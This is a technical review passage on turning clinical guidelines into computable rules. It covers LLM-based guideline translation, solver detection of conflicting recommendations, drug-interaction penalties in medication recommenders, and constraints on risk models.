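The expansion is necessary because a prescription can break one recommendation in several ways. Take the advice to treat early type 2 diabetes with metformin first and an alpha-glucosidase inhibitor second. A patient may be at the first or second stage, and the doctor may choose metformin, the inhibitor or some other drug, which makes six combinations. Three of them are wrong, each for a different reason: the inhibitor too early, another drug at the first stage, and another drug at the second. In general,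 a recommendation with $N$ lines of treatment produces

$$
N + (N-1) + \dots + 1 = \frac{N(N+1)}{2}
$$

rules, one for each way of prescribing something that comes later in the order than the patient's current stage. Drugs outside the guideline count as the last line.

The program works out the stage by checking whether earlier treatments failed or caused side effects. Records rarely hold this information in a usable form, so the program asks the doctor and stores the answer. The team left out facts that change quickly or that nobody knows at the time of prescribing, such as whether the heart has been fibrillating for less than 48 hours, and accepted that the set of rules would be incomplete.

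The team also had to write down knowledge that the guidelines left unstated. For example, a doctor can lower the dose of a drug that causes side effects, and shouldn't normally combine two drugs of the same class. They found eight such principles, most of which had exceptions. The advice not to repeat a treatment that recently failed had exceptions for 15 of the 113 treatments.

By the end of development, the program passed all 2,392 test prescriptions, which the team had written for 202 invented patients. This is limited evidence that the rules match the guidelines, because the team wrote the tests from its own reading of the guidelines and used them while building the program. A physician compared the rules with the original texts, which led to eight changes across three of the six rule sets. One change corrected how the program handled diabetic patients with a particular form of kidney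 failure. The designers also turned the program's behavior into a decision tree and, on reading it, found a rule that ranked fibrates below statins for all lipid disorders, although this ranking holds only for high cholesterol.

Different encoders can also produce quite different rules. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Altammami, Ares-Rufo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 47 studies of automated guideline work. In one study, researchers compared two sets of rules for high blood pressure, one made through a structured document format and one by hand. The sets had 104 and 98 rules, but only 37% of the logic was identical.

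### Languages for writing rules

Developers can write rules in any programming language, but a hospital can reuse another hospital's rules only if both use the same format. Arden Syntax, GLIF (Guideline Interchange Format) and PROforma are older formats designed for this. Most current work uses CQL (Clinical Quality Language) with FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), HL7's standard for exchanging health records.

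| Language | Basic unit | What it can express |
|---|---|---|
| Arden Syntax | a separate module for each decision | an event, the data to fetch, a test and an action, such as an alert when a new creatinine result arrives |
| GLIF | a flowchart | decisions, actions, branches, repeated steps and flowcharts inside other flowcharts |
| PROforma | a network of tasks | plans, actions, requests for missing data, and decisions that weigh arguments for and against each option |
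| CQL | a named question about the record | codes, quantities with units, time relations and unknown values |
| FHIR-based guideline | a package of linked files | recommendations and actions, with conditions in CQL and links to the evidence |

Any of these formats can express a single dosing rule. *Applying openEHR's Guideline Definition Language to the SITS international stroke treatment registry* reports that guideline recommendations tend to fit an if-then-else form, but that complex chemotherapy regimens need more than that. A regimen runs over several cycles, with doses that depend on earlier blood counts, and a flowchart or task network can represent that sequence directly.

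The older languages had a more practical weakness. Reviews that *Retrospective checking of compliance with practice guidelines for acute stroke care* cites found no standard way to represent patient data or connect guideline models to health records. Two hospitals could share the apixaban logic, but each had to write its own code to find the patient's weight. CQL combined with FHIR addresses this by naming the fields in a common format. The core of the apixaban rule looks like this:

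```
define "Low weight": "Latest weight" <= 60 'kg'

define "Reduce dose":
  ("Age 80 or over" and "Low weight")
    or ("Age 80 or over" and "High creatinine")
    or ("Low weight" and "High creatinine")
```

The author defines the other names in the same way. The unit is part of the comparison, so a weight in pounds still works if the software can convert it. If it can't, HL7 requires the result to be null, which is safer than comparing the numbers without their units. CQL also has phrases for timing, such as "within 3 days of", and it can check whether a diagnosis code belongs to a named set.

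CQL only runs queries on the patient record. A separate FHIR file links the result to an action and can include the evidence. Altammami and colleagues describe encoding the recommendation to treat COVID-19 with dexamethasone in FHIR, along with the evidence and the panel's reasons. A common format doesn't fill in missing data, however. MITRE's *Clinical Quality Language (CQL)* advises users to check first that the FHIR data they need are available, complete and consistently coded.

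### Language models as translators

Translating guidelines by hand requires people who understand both medicine and formal logic, so researchers have tried using large language models instead. NICE issues clinical guidance for England and Wales. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to translate the sections of NICE guidelines on diagnosing and staging pancreatic and lung cancer.

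The model worked in three steps. It first listed the medical terms in the text, such as symptoms and scans. It then defined relations between them, such as a patient having a symptom or a doctor offering a scan. Finally it combined these into rules for a logic program. Each prompt included six worked examples from the pancreatic cancer guideline, and the software saved the result of every step so that an expert could correct it. One of the rules suggests an urgent CT scan for patients of 60 or older who have lost weight and have at least one of seven other symptoms. In the notation of these programs, the apixaban rule could read:

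```
reduce_dose :-
  2 { age_80_or_over; low_weight; high_creatinine } 3.
```

The action comes before the ":-" sign and the conditions after it. The 2 and the 3 mean that at least two and at most three of the listed criteria must hold.

Three clinicians compared each rule with the original sentence. They rated 54.8% of the three-step method's lung cancer rules as fully correct, compared with 58.2% when the model produced the rules in a single step, a difference well within chance. The three-step method did better on pancreatic cancer, but there its worked examples came from the guideline it was translating. The lung cancer result is therefore a better guide to how the method would do on a new text.

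Most errors were omissions. The model dropped words such as "urgent", and it failed to represent the order of events in the advice to offer a scan before draining the bile duct. It rarely invented content, though for pancreatic cancer the clinicians found one rule for a specialized pancreatic scan where NICE asked for an ordinary CT. The model produced no rule for some sentences, including one recommending that every cancer alliance have rapid access to a certain kind of scanner, but that omission does no harm because the recommendation concerns organizations rather than patients.

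Gupta and colleagues then ran the pancreatic cancer rules on 20 short case descriptions written by oncologists. The language model turned each description into facts, and a solver worked out which recommendations followed. On average, 89.4% of the program's recommendations were correct (precision), and it found 76.6% of those it should have made (recall). Many of the misses occurred because the same rule failed to fire in at least seven cases. The researchers attribute most errors to wrong or missing patient facts, not to the rules, but the cases tested only about 64% of the rules.

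Missing data is a particular problem for this kind of program because it treats any fact it doesn't have as false. One rule offers a scan to patients who have pancreatic abnormalities but not jaundice. If nobody recorded whether a patient had jaundice, the program treats it as absent and offers the scan. Gupta and colleagues warn about this and want clinicians to separate absent findings from unknown ones before the program is put to real use.

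A second 2026 project had a higher success rate under a strict standard. Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, used DeepSeek-V3.1 to translate drug recommendations from 12 Chinese guidelines into rules. One expert checked 565 rules and accepted 80.1% as exact. In more than half of the faulty rules, the model had left out context given elsewhere in the document. For instance, a recommendation under the heading "Treatment for T2DM" (type 2 diabetes) could become a rule for all patients because the sentence itself didn't mention diabetes.

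The two success rates aren't comparable because the guidelines, tasks and standards differ. Both are high enough for a first draft but far too low for unreviewed use. An overly broad rule will produce alerts for the wrong patients, which clinicians can notice, but a missing rule produces no alert for them to question. To find missing rules, reviewers need to go through the guideline sentence by sentence as well as reading the rules.

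### Finding rules that conflict

Correctly translated guidelines can still contradict each other, because different specialist societies write them for different diseases. Xie and Du studied advice on SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs that also protect the heart and kidneys. One rule recommends them for patients with type 2 diabetes and an eGFR, a measure of kidney function, of 30 to 45. Another forbids them for patients whose low blood pressure causes symptoms. Each rule makes sense on its own, but they conflict when a patient meets both conditions.

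A satisfiability solver finds such cases without needing any patient records. Given a set of logical conditions, it either produces an example that meets all of them or proves that no example exists. For two rules with conditions $C_1$ and $C_2$, the program asks the solver for three kinds of patient:

| Meets both | Meets only $C_1$ | Meets only $C_2$ | How the conditions relate | If one rule recommends the drug and the other forbids it |
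|---|---|---|---|---|
| impossible | any | any | no shared patients | no conflict |
| possible | impossible | impossible | the same patients | intrinsic conflict |
| possible | impossible | possible | $C_1$ is a special case of $C_2$ | implication conflict |
| possible | possible | possible | the groups overlap | local conflict |

For the two SGLT2 rules, the solver can produce an example patient with diabetes, an eGFR of 38 and symptomatic low blood pressure, who meets both rules' conditions. It can also produce patients who meet only one rule's conditions. The groups overlap and the actions oppose each other, so this is a local conflict. If one rule had required an eGFR below 30 and the other an eGFR above 45, the solver would have proved that no patient could meet both.

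After correcting the translation errors by hand, Xie and Du found 2,442 local conflicts, 115 implication conflicts and 37 intrinsic ones. They report that 90.6% of the conflicts were local, though their own counts give 94.1%. Local conflicts arise only when a patient has several conditions at once, so checking each disease separately would miss them.

These numbers are a poor measure of how often the societies disagree, because the program counts pairs of rules. If 50 rules recommend a drug in different situations and 20 forbid it, they can form up to 1,000 conflicting pairs. Many of these pairs would consist of a recommendation and a contraindication that the recommendation's writers expected doctors to know. The implication group also includes pairs of rules that a doctor can follow together. In the published example, one rule forbids metformin below an eGFR of 30 and the other advises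 avoiding it below 45, so a doctor who withholds it from a patient at 25 obeys both. The intrinsic conflicts are the clearest contradictions, such as a rule to continue SGLT2 inhibitors in patients on dialysis and another to stop them.

Xie and Du also tested whether language models could find conflicts without a solver. On 226 pairs of rules, their full pipeline found 89.8% of the conflicts with a precision of 82.6%, for an F1 score (a combined measure of the two) of 0.861. GPT-5 found only 18.6%, for an F1 score of 0.298. The comparison favors the pipeline because the researchers built the test set from its output and then had experts correct it, so a conflict the pipeline had never detected was unlikely to be included. Newer models may also do better than GPT-5. But the gap is very large, and a solver has a lasting advantage because its answer is a proof when the rules are right.

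The method looks only for pairs of rules that disagree about the same drug, so it can miss conflicts that involve interactions. Suppose a heart guideline recommends amiodarone, a cholesterol guideline recommends simvastatin, and an interaction rule forbids the combination. A doctor can follow any two of these rules but not all three. To catch this, a developer has to give the solver all the rules at once. The solver also needs basic medical facts, or it will report conflicts in impossible patients, such as one with both type 1 and type 2 diabetes.

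Guidelines also have gaps where no rule applies. In one study of high blood pressure that Altammami and colleagues reviewed, formal checking showed that the guidelines explicitly covered only 12.6% of possible patient profiles. They covered a larger share of patients, 55%, because some profiles are much more common than others. For the remaining patients, a program may report "no violation" only because it had no rule to apply.

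### Resolving a conflict

A solver can show that two rules conflict, but not which one should take precedence. Xie and Du only detect conflicts and leave automatic resolution to future work. In the meantime, a developer can rank the rules, let prohibitions override other rules, or refer the case to a clinician.

Ranking works best when one rule is a special case of the other. A rule against metformin in severe kidney disease can override general advice to give it in type 2 diabetes, because the first rule was written specifically for patients with severe kidney disease. In a local conflict, neither rule's patient group contains the other's, so the developer has to rank the rules by something else, such as date, strength of evidence or the danger of each disease. People have to agree on that ranking and defend it, and a fixed ranking can't account for how ill a particular patient is. For example,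 it would give low blood pressure the same weight whether it causes slight dizziness or fainting.

Hard exclusion, in which the program removes any drug that a rule forbids, is simpler. It would settle most of the SGLT2 conflicts at once, and it is easy to test and explain. But patients with several diseases meet the most prohibitions, so they may lose drugs that would have helped them. Hard exclusion also makes translation errors more serious. If a contraindication loses its condition, as happened to some recommendations in Xie and Du's project, the program will withhold the drug from everyone.

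Exclusion can also leave no options. When this happens, the program from Lamy and colleagues relaxes the order of treatment. If a patient can't take any first-line drug, the program accepts a second-line one, then a third-line one. If no drug remains, the guideline doesn't contain enough information for a decision.

The remaining option is to refer the conflict to a clinician, which takes time and delays treatment. If referrals are frequent, clinicians may also start approving them without much thought. A useful referral would include both rules and the patient facts that triggered them. The clinician may then find an option that neither rule includes. For the patient with diabetes, kidney disease and low blood pressure, this could mean reducing another blood-pressure drug and keeping the SGLT2 inhibitor.

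## Penalties and shape limits during training

Training is the earliest of the three points at which a rule can act directly on a model's output. A program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal values to lower a number called the loss. For a medication recommender, the loss normally measures how far the predicted probabilities are from what doctors prescribed. A soft constraint adds a penalty to this loss for recommending flagged drug pairs. For a risk score, a developer can instead restrict how the estimate responds to a measurement, or give extra weight to cases that a guideline handles well.

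### From an interaction graph to a penalty

The usual penalty multiplies the predicted probabilities of the two drugs in each flagged pair and adds up the products:

$$
L_{\text{DDI}} = \sum_{\text{flagged pairs } (i,j)} p_i \, p_j
$$

In the six-drug example, the list flags amiodarone (0.90) with warfarin (0.80), simvastatin (0.75) and digoxin (0.70). Treating the scores as probabilities gives

$$
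0.90 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.75 + 0.90 \times 0.70 = 0.72 + 0.675 + 0.63 = 2.025
$$

If the model picked each drug independently with these probabilities, it would pick about two flagged pairs on average. Lowering amiodarone to 0.30 reduces the penalty to 0.24 + 0.225 + 0.21 = 0.675. The three highest-scoring drugs are then warfarin, simvastatin and digoxin, and no two of them form a flagged pair.

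Training works by small adjustments, so it needs a penalty that responds to small changes in each drug's probability. Counting the flagged pairs in the final set would be more direct, but the count changes only when a drug enters or leaves the set. Raising amiodarone's probability by 0.01 adds 0.0225 to the penalty, while raising warfarin's by 0.01 adds 0.009. The penalty therefore pushes amiodarone's probability down two and a half times as hard as warfarin's. In general, it pushes hardest on drugs with many probable partners, whether or not those interactions are the most dangerous. A developer could give more dangerous pairs a larger weight, but the recommenders below mostly use yes-or-no graphs.

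The accuracy part of the loss has the opposite effect. Suppose the doctor did prescribe amiodarone. The standard accuracy loss for a prescribed drug is $-\ln p$, which rises by 1.10, from 0.11 to 1.20, as the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.30. The penalty falls by 1.35. The change therefore lowers the total loss if the two parts count equally, but raises it if the penalty counts for less than about 0.81 times as much as accuracy. Much of the research on these penalties is about how to set that weight.

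If amiodarone's score drops only to 0.71, the penalty falls by 21%, but amiodarone still ranks above digoxin and the patient gets the same three drugs.

### SafeDrug's target rate

SafeDrug, the 2021 recommender from Yang and colleagues, sets the weight automatically. Its loss is a mixture of an accuracy part and the interaction penalty:

$$
L = \beta \, L_{\text{accuracy}} + (1-\beta)\, L_{\text{DDI}}
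$$

The weight $\beta$ depends on $r$, the DDI rate of the drugs the model currently recommends for the patient, and on a target rate $\gamma$ that the developer chooses:

$$
\beta = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r \le \gamma \\ \max\left(0,\; 1 - \dfrac{r-\gamma}{K}\right) & \text{if } r > \gamma \end{cases}
$$

Yang and colleagues used a target of 0.06 and set $K$, which controls how quickly the weight shifts, to 0.05. For a patient whose recommended drugs have a DDI rate of 0.08, $\beta$ is 1 − 0.02/0.05 = 0.6, so accuracy gets 60% of the weight and the penalty 40%. At or below 0.06, training ignores interactions. At 0.11 or above, it ignores what the doctor prescribed. (SafeDrug's penalty counts each pair in both directions, which would make the running example 4.05 instead of 2.025.)

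To see how well the target controls the result, the team trained a separate model for each of nine targets. Five of them show the pattern:

| Target DDI rate | DDI rate reached | Drugs per recommendation | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.0073 | 13.8 | 0.420 |
| 0.02 | 0.0254 | 17.6 | 0.474 |
| 0.04 | 0.0381 | 18.9 | 0.508 |
| 0.06 | 0.0589 | 19.9 | 0.521 |
| 0.08 | 0.0722 | 20.8 | 0.525 |

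Lowering the target from 0.08 to 0.04 nearly halves the DDI rate and only slightly reduces agreement with doctors. Below 0.04, agreement drops quickly and the model recommends fewer drugs. The model exceeded the target at the four strictest of the nine settings, although Yang and colleagues describe the target as an upper bound that holds in most cases. Judging by the averages, even a target of zero left roughly two flagged pairs for every three recommended sets.

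The paper's main result is a 19.43% lower DDI rate and 2.88% higher Jaccard similarity than earlier models, but the two figures use different comparison models. The first compares SafeDrug's DDI rate of 0.0589 with the 0.0731 of LEAP, which had the lowest DDI rate of the earlier models but also the worst accuracy. The second compares SafeDrug's Jaccard similarity with that of GAMENet, the most accurate earlier model. SafeDrug's DDI rate is about 32% lower than GAMENet's.

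The penalty is not the only part of SafeDrug that lowers its drug-drug interaction (DDI) rate. The model also uses the chemical structure of drugs, and one of its components connects each drug only to the fragments its molecules contain. Removing that restriction while keeping the penalty raised the DDI rate from 0.0589 to 0.0652. SafeDrug's recommendations also matched doctors' prescriptions less closely for patients whose prescriptions contained many interactions, because it tends to recommend fewer drugs for them. Those patients' doctors may have had good reasons to accept the risk.

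### Before and after SafeDrug

GAMENet (2019) uses two graphs, one of drugs that doctors prescribed together and one of drugs that interact. Yang and colleagues found that it still had the highest DDI rate in their comparison, 8.6%, above the 8.1% in doctors' own prescriptions. They attribute this to its reliance on past drug combinations, which contain many interactions. MoleRec (2023) learns which parts of drug molecules matter for a given patient and adjusts the weight of the interaction penalty during training.

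Li and colleagues retested all three models alongside their own EviDrug, on MIMIC-IV and two smaller intensive-care datasets, NWICU from Northwestern and SICdb from Salzburg. RETAIN, which uses no interaction data, is a useful baseline. Each cell gives the Jaccard similarity followed by the DDI rate:

| Model | MIMIC-IV | NWICU | SICdb |
|---|---|---|---|
| RETAIN | 0.433 / 0.065 | 0.350 / 0.134 | 0.452 / 0.143 |
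| GAMENet | 0.419 / 0.068 | 0.352 / 0.122 | 0.441 / 0.136 |
| SafeDrug | 0.407 / 0.057 | 0.310 / 0.080 | 0.396 / 0.058 |
| MoleRec | 0.420 / 0.066 | 0.329 / 0.082 | 0.405 / 0.055 |
| EviDrug | 0.499 / 0.052 | 0.452 / 0.104 | 0.495 / 0.118 |

On MIMIC-IV, GAMENet and MoleRec have slightly higher DDI rates than RETAIN, so their interaction data brought no visible benefit there. On the two smaller datasets, SafeDrug and MoleRec had DDI rates about 40% to 60% lower than RETAIN's, but agreed somewhat less with doctors. SafeDrug's formula may explain why its effect differed between datasets. If the target was still 0.06, a typical MIMIC-IV patient's rate was already close to it, so the penalty rarely had much weight. In the other datasets, typical rates were above 0.11, where the formula gives the penalty all the weight.

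The comparison isn't entirely fair to the older models. Li and colleagues trained each older model once but EviDrug three times, and they selected every drug with a probability of at least 0.3, whereas SafeDrug's designers used a threshold of 0.5. Still, EviDrug's DDI rate on SICdb is about twice SafeDrug's, so the most accurate model doesn't always have the lowest rate.

### Newer ways to set the weight

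Saxena and Shibata (2026), in *GraphDiffMed*, also aim for a DDI rate of 0.06. Their weight rises smoothly as the rate $r$ moves above the target:

$$
\beta = \beta_0 \left(1 - \exp\left(-2.5 \times \frac{r - 0.06}{0.06}\right)\right)
$$

At a rate of 0.08, the weight is about 57% of its base value $\beta_0$. Below the target, the formula as written gives a negative weight, which would reward interactions, so a working program needs to stop it at zero. The model also uses the interaction graph to set its attention to earlier hospital stays. For each earlier stay, it calculates the share of possible pairs between the old and current drug lists that interact, and adds a small multiple of this share to the stay's attention score.

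On MIMIC-III, GraphDiffMed agreed best with doctors among the ten methods compared, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.558. Its drug-drug interaction (DDI) rate was 0.0718, well above the target. PROMISE, an earlier method, had the lowest DDI rate at 0.0653, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.533. Using the graph in GraphDiffMed's attention step made little difference to its DDI rate, which was 0.0724 without the graph on the same patient data. That difference is smaller than the variation between training runs.

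Saxena and Shibata argue that a slightly higher DDI rate can reflect more complete treatment of complex patients, and that some interacting pairs are necessary in intensive care and manageable with monitoring. The second point is right, but their results don't support the first very well, because CIDGMed, another method in the comparison, recommended slightly more drugs (22.5 against 22.1) with a lower DDI rate of 0.0684.

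The penalty's small size may be a simpler explanation. GraphDiffMed multiplies the penalty by 0.0005 and divides it by the square of the number of recommended drugs. For the invented patient's original set of amiodarone, warfarin and simvastatin, the result is about 0.00016. If the doctor prescribed the same three drugs, the average accuracy loss over all six candidates is about 0.46, roughly 3,000 times larger. The base weight would have to be very large for the penalty to have much effect.

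EviDrug adjusts its penalty according to the recommendations it actually produces. Li and colleagues first train the model for accuracy, measure its DDI rate on one hospital stay from each training patient, and set the target at 90% of that rate. They then continue training with the penalty switched on. After each pass through the data, the program measures the new rate $r_e$ and updates the penalty weight $\lambda$:

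$$
\lambda_{e+1} = \lambda_e + \eta\,(r_e - \text{target})
$$

The constant $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment, and the program keeps $\lambda$ between zero and a maximum. The penalty gets stronger in the next pass if the model still recommends too many interacting drugs, and weaker if the interaction rate has fallen below the target. The feedback comes from the finished sets of recommended drugs, which avoids a penalty that shrinks while the recommendations stay the same.

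Li and colleagues compared the feedback rule with fixed weights, starting each time from the same model and training for the same number of passes. The resulting DDI rates were:

| Penalty weight | MIMIC-IV | NWICU | SICdb |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.0574 | 0.1127 | 0.1260 |
| Fixed at 0.05 | 0.0528 | 0.1010 | 0.1202 |
| Fixed at 0.1 | 0.0491 | 0.1028 | 0.1179 |
| Feedback rule | 0.0522 | 0.1043 | 0.1181 |

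The feedback rule lowered the rate by 6% to 9% compared with no penalty and left accuracy almost unchanged. But a fixed weight of 0.1 did slightly better on all three datasets, with nearly the same accuracy. A fixed weight of 1 was too strong, and in all nine runs the selection procedure, which rejects models that lose too much accuracy, went back to the model from before the penalty. The feedback rule also started from a weight of 1 but corrected itself, which could save a developer from searching for a good value.

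EviDrug's penalty also differs in form because it divides the flagged pairs by all pairs, so training can lower it by adding harmless drugs. With the running example's scores used directly as selection weights, the penalty starts at 2.025/6.21, or about 0.33. Raising the scores for omeprazole and vitamin D to 0.90 would lower it to about 0.20 without removing any flagged pair. Li and colleagues limit this by rejecting any model whose average number of drugs changes by more than 10%.

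### Limits on the shape of a risk estimate

For a risk score, medical knowledge often concerns direction. If two patients with prostate cancer are alike except that one has a more advanced tumor, that patient shouldn't get the better survival estimate. A monotonicity limit makes this a requirement. If $f(s, x)$ is the predicted chance of survival for stage $s$ and other characteristics $x$, then

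$$
f(s', x) \le f(s, x) \quad \text{whenever } s' > s
$$

A developer can turn this into a penalty by comparing the model's survival estimates for the same patient at different stages. If the model predicts 70% survival at one stage and 74% at the next, the violation is 0.04, and training adjusts the model to shrink it. Some models allow a stricter method, including XGBoost, which adds together the outputs of many small decision trees. While building each tree, the software can reject any split that would give the more advanced group better survival, and restrict later splits so that they can't reverse the order. Because each tree preserves the order, their sum does too. Although the limit takes effect during training, it is a hard constraint in the sense that it holds for every patient, including those who weren't in the training data.

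Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, tested such limits on records of 85,432 US men treated for prostate cancer with surgery or radiation. The model used 23 features to predict whether a patient would survive ten years after treatment. Without limits, it learned some implausible patterns. For example, when the researchers set every test patient's tumor stage to the same value, averaged the predictions and repeated this for the other stages, predicted survival sometimes rose as the stage advanced. This happened even with 68,345 patients in the training data, and at common values as well as rare ones.

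To find out which patterns to require, the team surveyed five clinicians. For each feature, the survey asked how an increase would affect survival if everything else stayed the same. The team kept the features for which a majority gave the same direction, then discussed them with the senior clinician on the project. This produced nine limits, all of which say that survival may not rise as the feature increases. They cover:

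- age and other illnesses
- four measures of cancer stage
- the level of PSA, a protein in the blood that tends to rise with prostate cancer
- two Gleason scores, which describe how abnormal the cancer cells look

The limits didn't change accuracy. The area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a random survivor a higher estimate than a random patient who died, was 0.77 with and without them. The team then repeated the comparison with smaller training sets, drawing 300 random samples at each of 18 sizes from 100 to 8,000 patients. The limits improved accuracy with 100 or 200 patients and made no difference with more. However, even with large samples, the two models' predictions for individual patients still differed. A developer who compared only the AUCs would miss these differences and see no reason to prefer the model that is consistent with the clinicians' knowledge.

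The result depends on whether the limits are correct. Vallon and colleagues found that limits contrary to clinical knowledge reduced accuracy. A one-way limit would also be wrong for a measurement such as blood potassium, which is dangerous when too low or too high. Missing data is another problem. Tumor stage was missing for 30% of these patients, and a limit that orders the recorded stages doesn't determine where a patient without one belongs.

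The team also checked whether clinicians could tell the two models apart. Six clinicians compared pairs of predictions for 216 patients. They saw the five features that had most influenced each prediction, but not which model had produced it. They were more likely to choose the model with limits when the explanations differed more, with the odds rising by about a third for each unit of difference. This suggests clinicians can spot large departures from what they know, but only one clinician saw each patient, and the result doesn't show that the limits improve care.

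### Guideline rules in a diabetes model

Some guideline rules give an outcome directly, so a developer can use them in more ways than a direction. In a case study on diabetes, Sirocchi and colleagues added medical knowledge at four stages of model building. They used a well-known dataset of 768 Pima women, a Native American population with high rates of diabetes, and predicted who would receive a diagnosis within five years. Two rules came from earlier work on public health guidelines:

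- a body mass index (BMI) of at least 30 and glucose of at least 126 means diabetes
- a BMI of at most 25 and glucose of at most 100 means healthy

The rules covered only 35% of the women and were correct for 26% of all the women, so they were wrong for about a quarter of those they covered. One problem may be the glucose cutoff of 126 mg/dL. That is the diagnostic threshold for fasting glucose, but the dataset records glucose two hours after a sugary drink, when 126 is normal and the diagnostic threshold is 200.

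The researchers tried eight additions, each against the same type of model without it. Recall is the share of women who developed diabetes that the model identified:

| Stage | Addition | Accuracy, before and after | Recall, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing data | clinical ranges instead of exact values | 0.712, 0.688 | 0.664, 0.632 |
| Preparing data | a causal network to fill in missing values | 0.713, 0.720 | 0.639, 0.641 |
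| Choosing inputs | removal of skin thickness | 0.762, 0.770 | 0.680, 0.693 |
| Choosing inputs | a formula for insulin sensitivity | 0.721, 0.719 | 0.642, 0.650 |
| Training | extra weight where a rule is right | 0.764, 0.754 | 0.597, 0.721 |
| Training | the rules as a decision tree's first splits | 0.713, 0.695 | 0.668, 0.670 |
| Checking output | the rules' answer combined with the model's | 0.765, 0.759 | 0.598, 0.668 |
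| Checking output | removal of predictions that contradict a rule | 0.767, 0.779 | 0.603, 0.647 |

The insulin-sensitivity formula is an example of using medical knowledge as a feature. It combines three measurements into one number:

$$
0.222 - 0.00333 \times \text{BMI} - 0.0000779 \times \text{insulin} - 0.000422 \times \text{age}
$$

This number replaced the three original inputs and became the second most important feature, after glucose. It made the model simpler without significantly changing accuracy. A feature doesn't constrain the output, though, because the model can still give it little weight or combine it with other inputs in an unexpected way.

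Putting the rules first in a decision tree separates the women into those covered by the diabetes rule, those covered by the healthy rule and everyone else. The tree then learns further splits within the groups where outcomes vary. Starting with the rules makes the tree's structure easier to explain, but again brought no significant gain in accuracy. The largest improvement in accuracy came from removing the 5.5% of predictions that contradicted a rule. The improved accuracy applies only to the remaining predictions, and someone would still have to assess the women whose predictions were removed.

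The biggest change in recall came from the new loss. For each woman whose outcome a rule predicted correctly, the program multiplied the usual loss by four. Suppose a rule predicted diabetes for a woman with a BMI of 33 and glucose of 140, the model gave her a 40% chance, and she developed it. Her loss would rise from 0.92 to 3.67, so her case would have more influence on training. If she had stayed healthy, the rule would have been wrong and her loss would not have been multiplied. Unlike a penalty for breaking a rule, this loss never pushes the model away from the recorded outcome when the rule is wrong.

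With this loss, the model correctly classified 97% of the women whom the rules classified correctly, up from 90%. It also found more of the women who developed diabetes, but it raised more false alarms. Precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell from 0.690 to 0.632.

It is unclear how much of this comes from the medical content of the rules. Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues used the same data and rules in a follow-up, *Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols for Enhanced Interpretability*. Its figures imply that about three quarters of the women whom the rules got right had diabetes, compared with about a third of the whole dataset. The new loss therefore gives extra weight mainly to women with diabetes. Giving extra weight to all women with diabetes, without any rule, might also have raised recall, but neither paper reports that comparison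 for the neural network.

The follow-up also varied the extra weight, on a scale where 0 means none and 3 matches the first study's fourfold weighting. Accuracy peaked between 1 and 1.5, and above 2 it fell below that of the ordinary model, so the original setting was too strong. At 1.5, accuracy was about the same as without the rules (0.765 against 0.762) and recall was higher (0.689 against 0.599). The model also got 96.5% of the cases that the rules got right. A developer can get most of the agreement with the rules without losing accuracy, but has to test several weights to find the right one.

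### What a penalty cannot promise

An interaction penalty lowers the average number or rate of flagged pairs in the training data, but it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular patient. A model can meet an average target of 0.06 if 90 patients have a DDI rate of 0.05 and ten have a rate of 0.15. The average won't show whether one of those ten gets a pair that almost nobody should take together.

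Many flagged pairs can remain. Li and colleagues separately analyzed MIMIC-IV patients who had received at least 11 drug classes during their previous stay, a group that made up more than three quarters of the test set. EviDrug recommended about 28 classes for each of these patients, including about 29 flagged pairs. Not all of these pairs are dangerous, but a penalty that treats every pair alike may not remove the most dangerous ones.

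Li and colleagues point out that their feedback rule adds no computation when the model makes a recommendation. The interaction graph changes the model's parameters during training, and nothing checks drug pairs against it afterward. If a regulator issues a new warning about a drug pair after training, the model will keep recommending that pair as before until someone retrains it or adds a separate check.

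Making the penalty stronger reduces the risk but can also remove drugs unnecessarily. Suppose amiodarone has a probability of 0.90 and ten flagged partners at 0.20 each. With a selection threshold of 0.5, the model recommends amiodarone and none of the partners, so there is no interaction to prevent. The penalty is still 10 × 0.90 × 0.20 = 1.8, almost as high as in the original example, and training will lower amiodarone's score. A limit applied when choosing the set would keep amiodarone in this case, because it acts only on drugs the patient would receive together.

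## Hard limits on the set of drugs a model may recommend

A hard limit acts after the model has scored the drugs, so a developer can add a new warning by editing the interaction graph, without retraining the model. Usually many sets of drugs fit within the budget of flagged pairs, and the quality of the recommendation depends on how the program chooses among them.

### Repairing a set one drug at a time

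The simplest method is greedy repair. The program starts with the highest-scoring drugs and removes the lower-scoring drug from a flagged pair, repeating this until the set is within the budget. It then goes through the excluded drugs from the highest score down, adding each one that keeps the set within the budget, until the set is back to its original size.

In the six-drug example with a budget of zero, the program starts with amiodarone, warfarin and simvastatin. It keeps amiodarone, which has the highest score, and removes warfarin and simvastatin because they interact with it. Digoxin also interacts with amiodarone, so the program adds omeprazole and vitamin D instead. The total score is 0.90 + 0.40 + 0.35 = 1.65.

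Another method first removes the drug with the most flagged partners in the set, in this case amiodarone, which has two. Warfarin and simvastatin stay, and digoxin fills the open place. The total is 2.25, the highest of any allowed set.

Removing the drug with the most conflicts can also be a mistake. Suppose the drugs that conflict with amiodarone had much lower scores, with warfarin at 0.45, simvastatin at 0.43 and digoxin at 0.30. The program would still remove amiodarone and end up with warfarin, simvastatin and omeprazole, for a total of 1.28. Greedy repair would keep amiodarone and reach 1.65 again.

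One-for-one swaps can correct some of these mistakes. The program tries replacing each selected drug with each excluded one, makes the swap that raises the total most without exceeding the budget, and repeats until no swap helps. Here, any single swap that brings amiodarone back leaves it in the set with warfarin or simvastatin, so the total stays at 1.28. Exact selection avoids this problem by finding the allowed set with the highest total.

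| Method | Total with the original scores | Total with lower scores for amiodarone's partners |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy repair | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Most conflicts first | 2.25 | 1.28 |
| Most conflicts first, then swaps | 2.25 | 1.28 |
| Exact selection | 2.25 | 1.65 |

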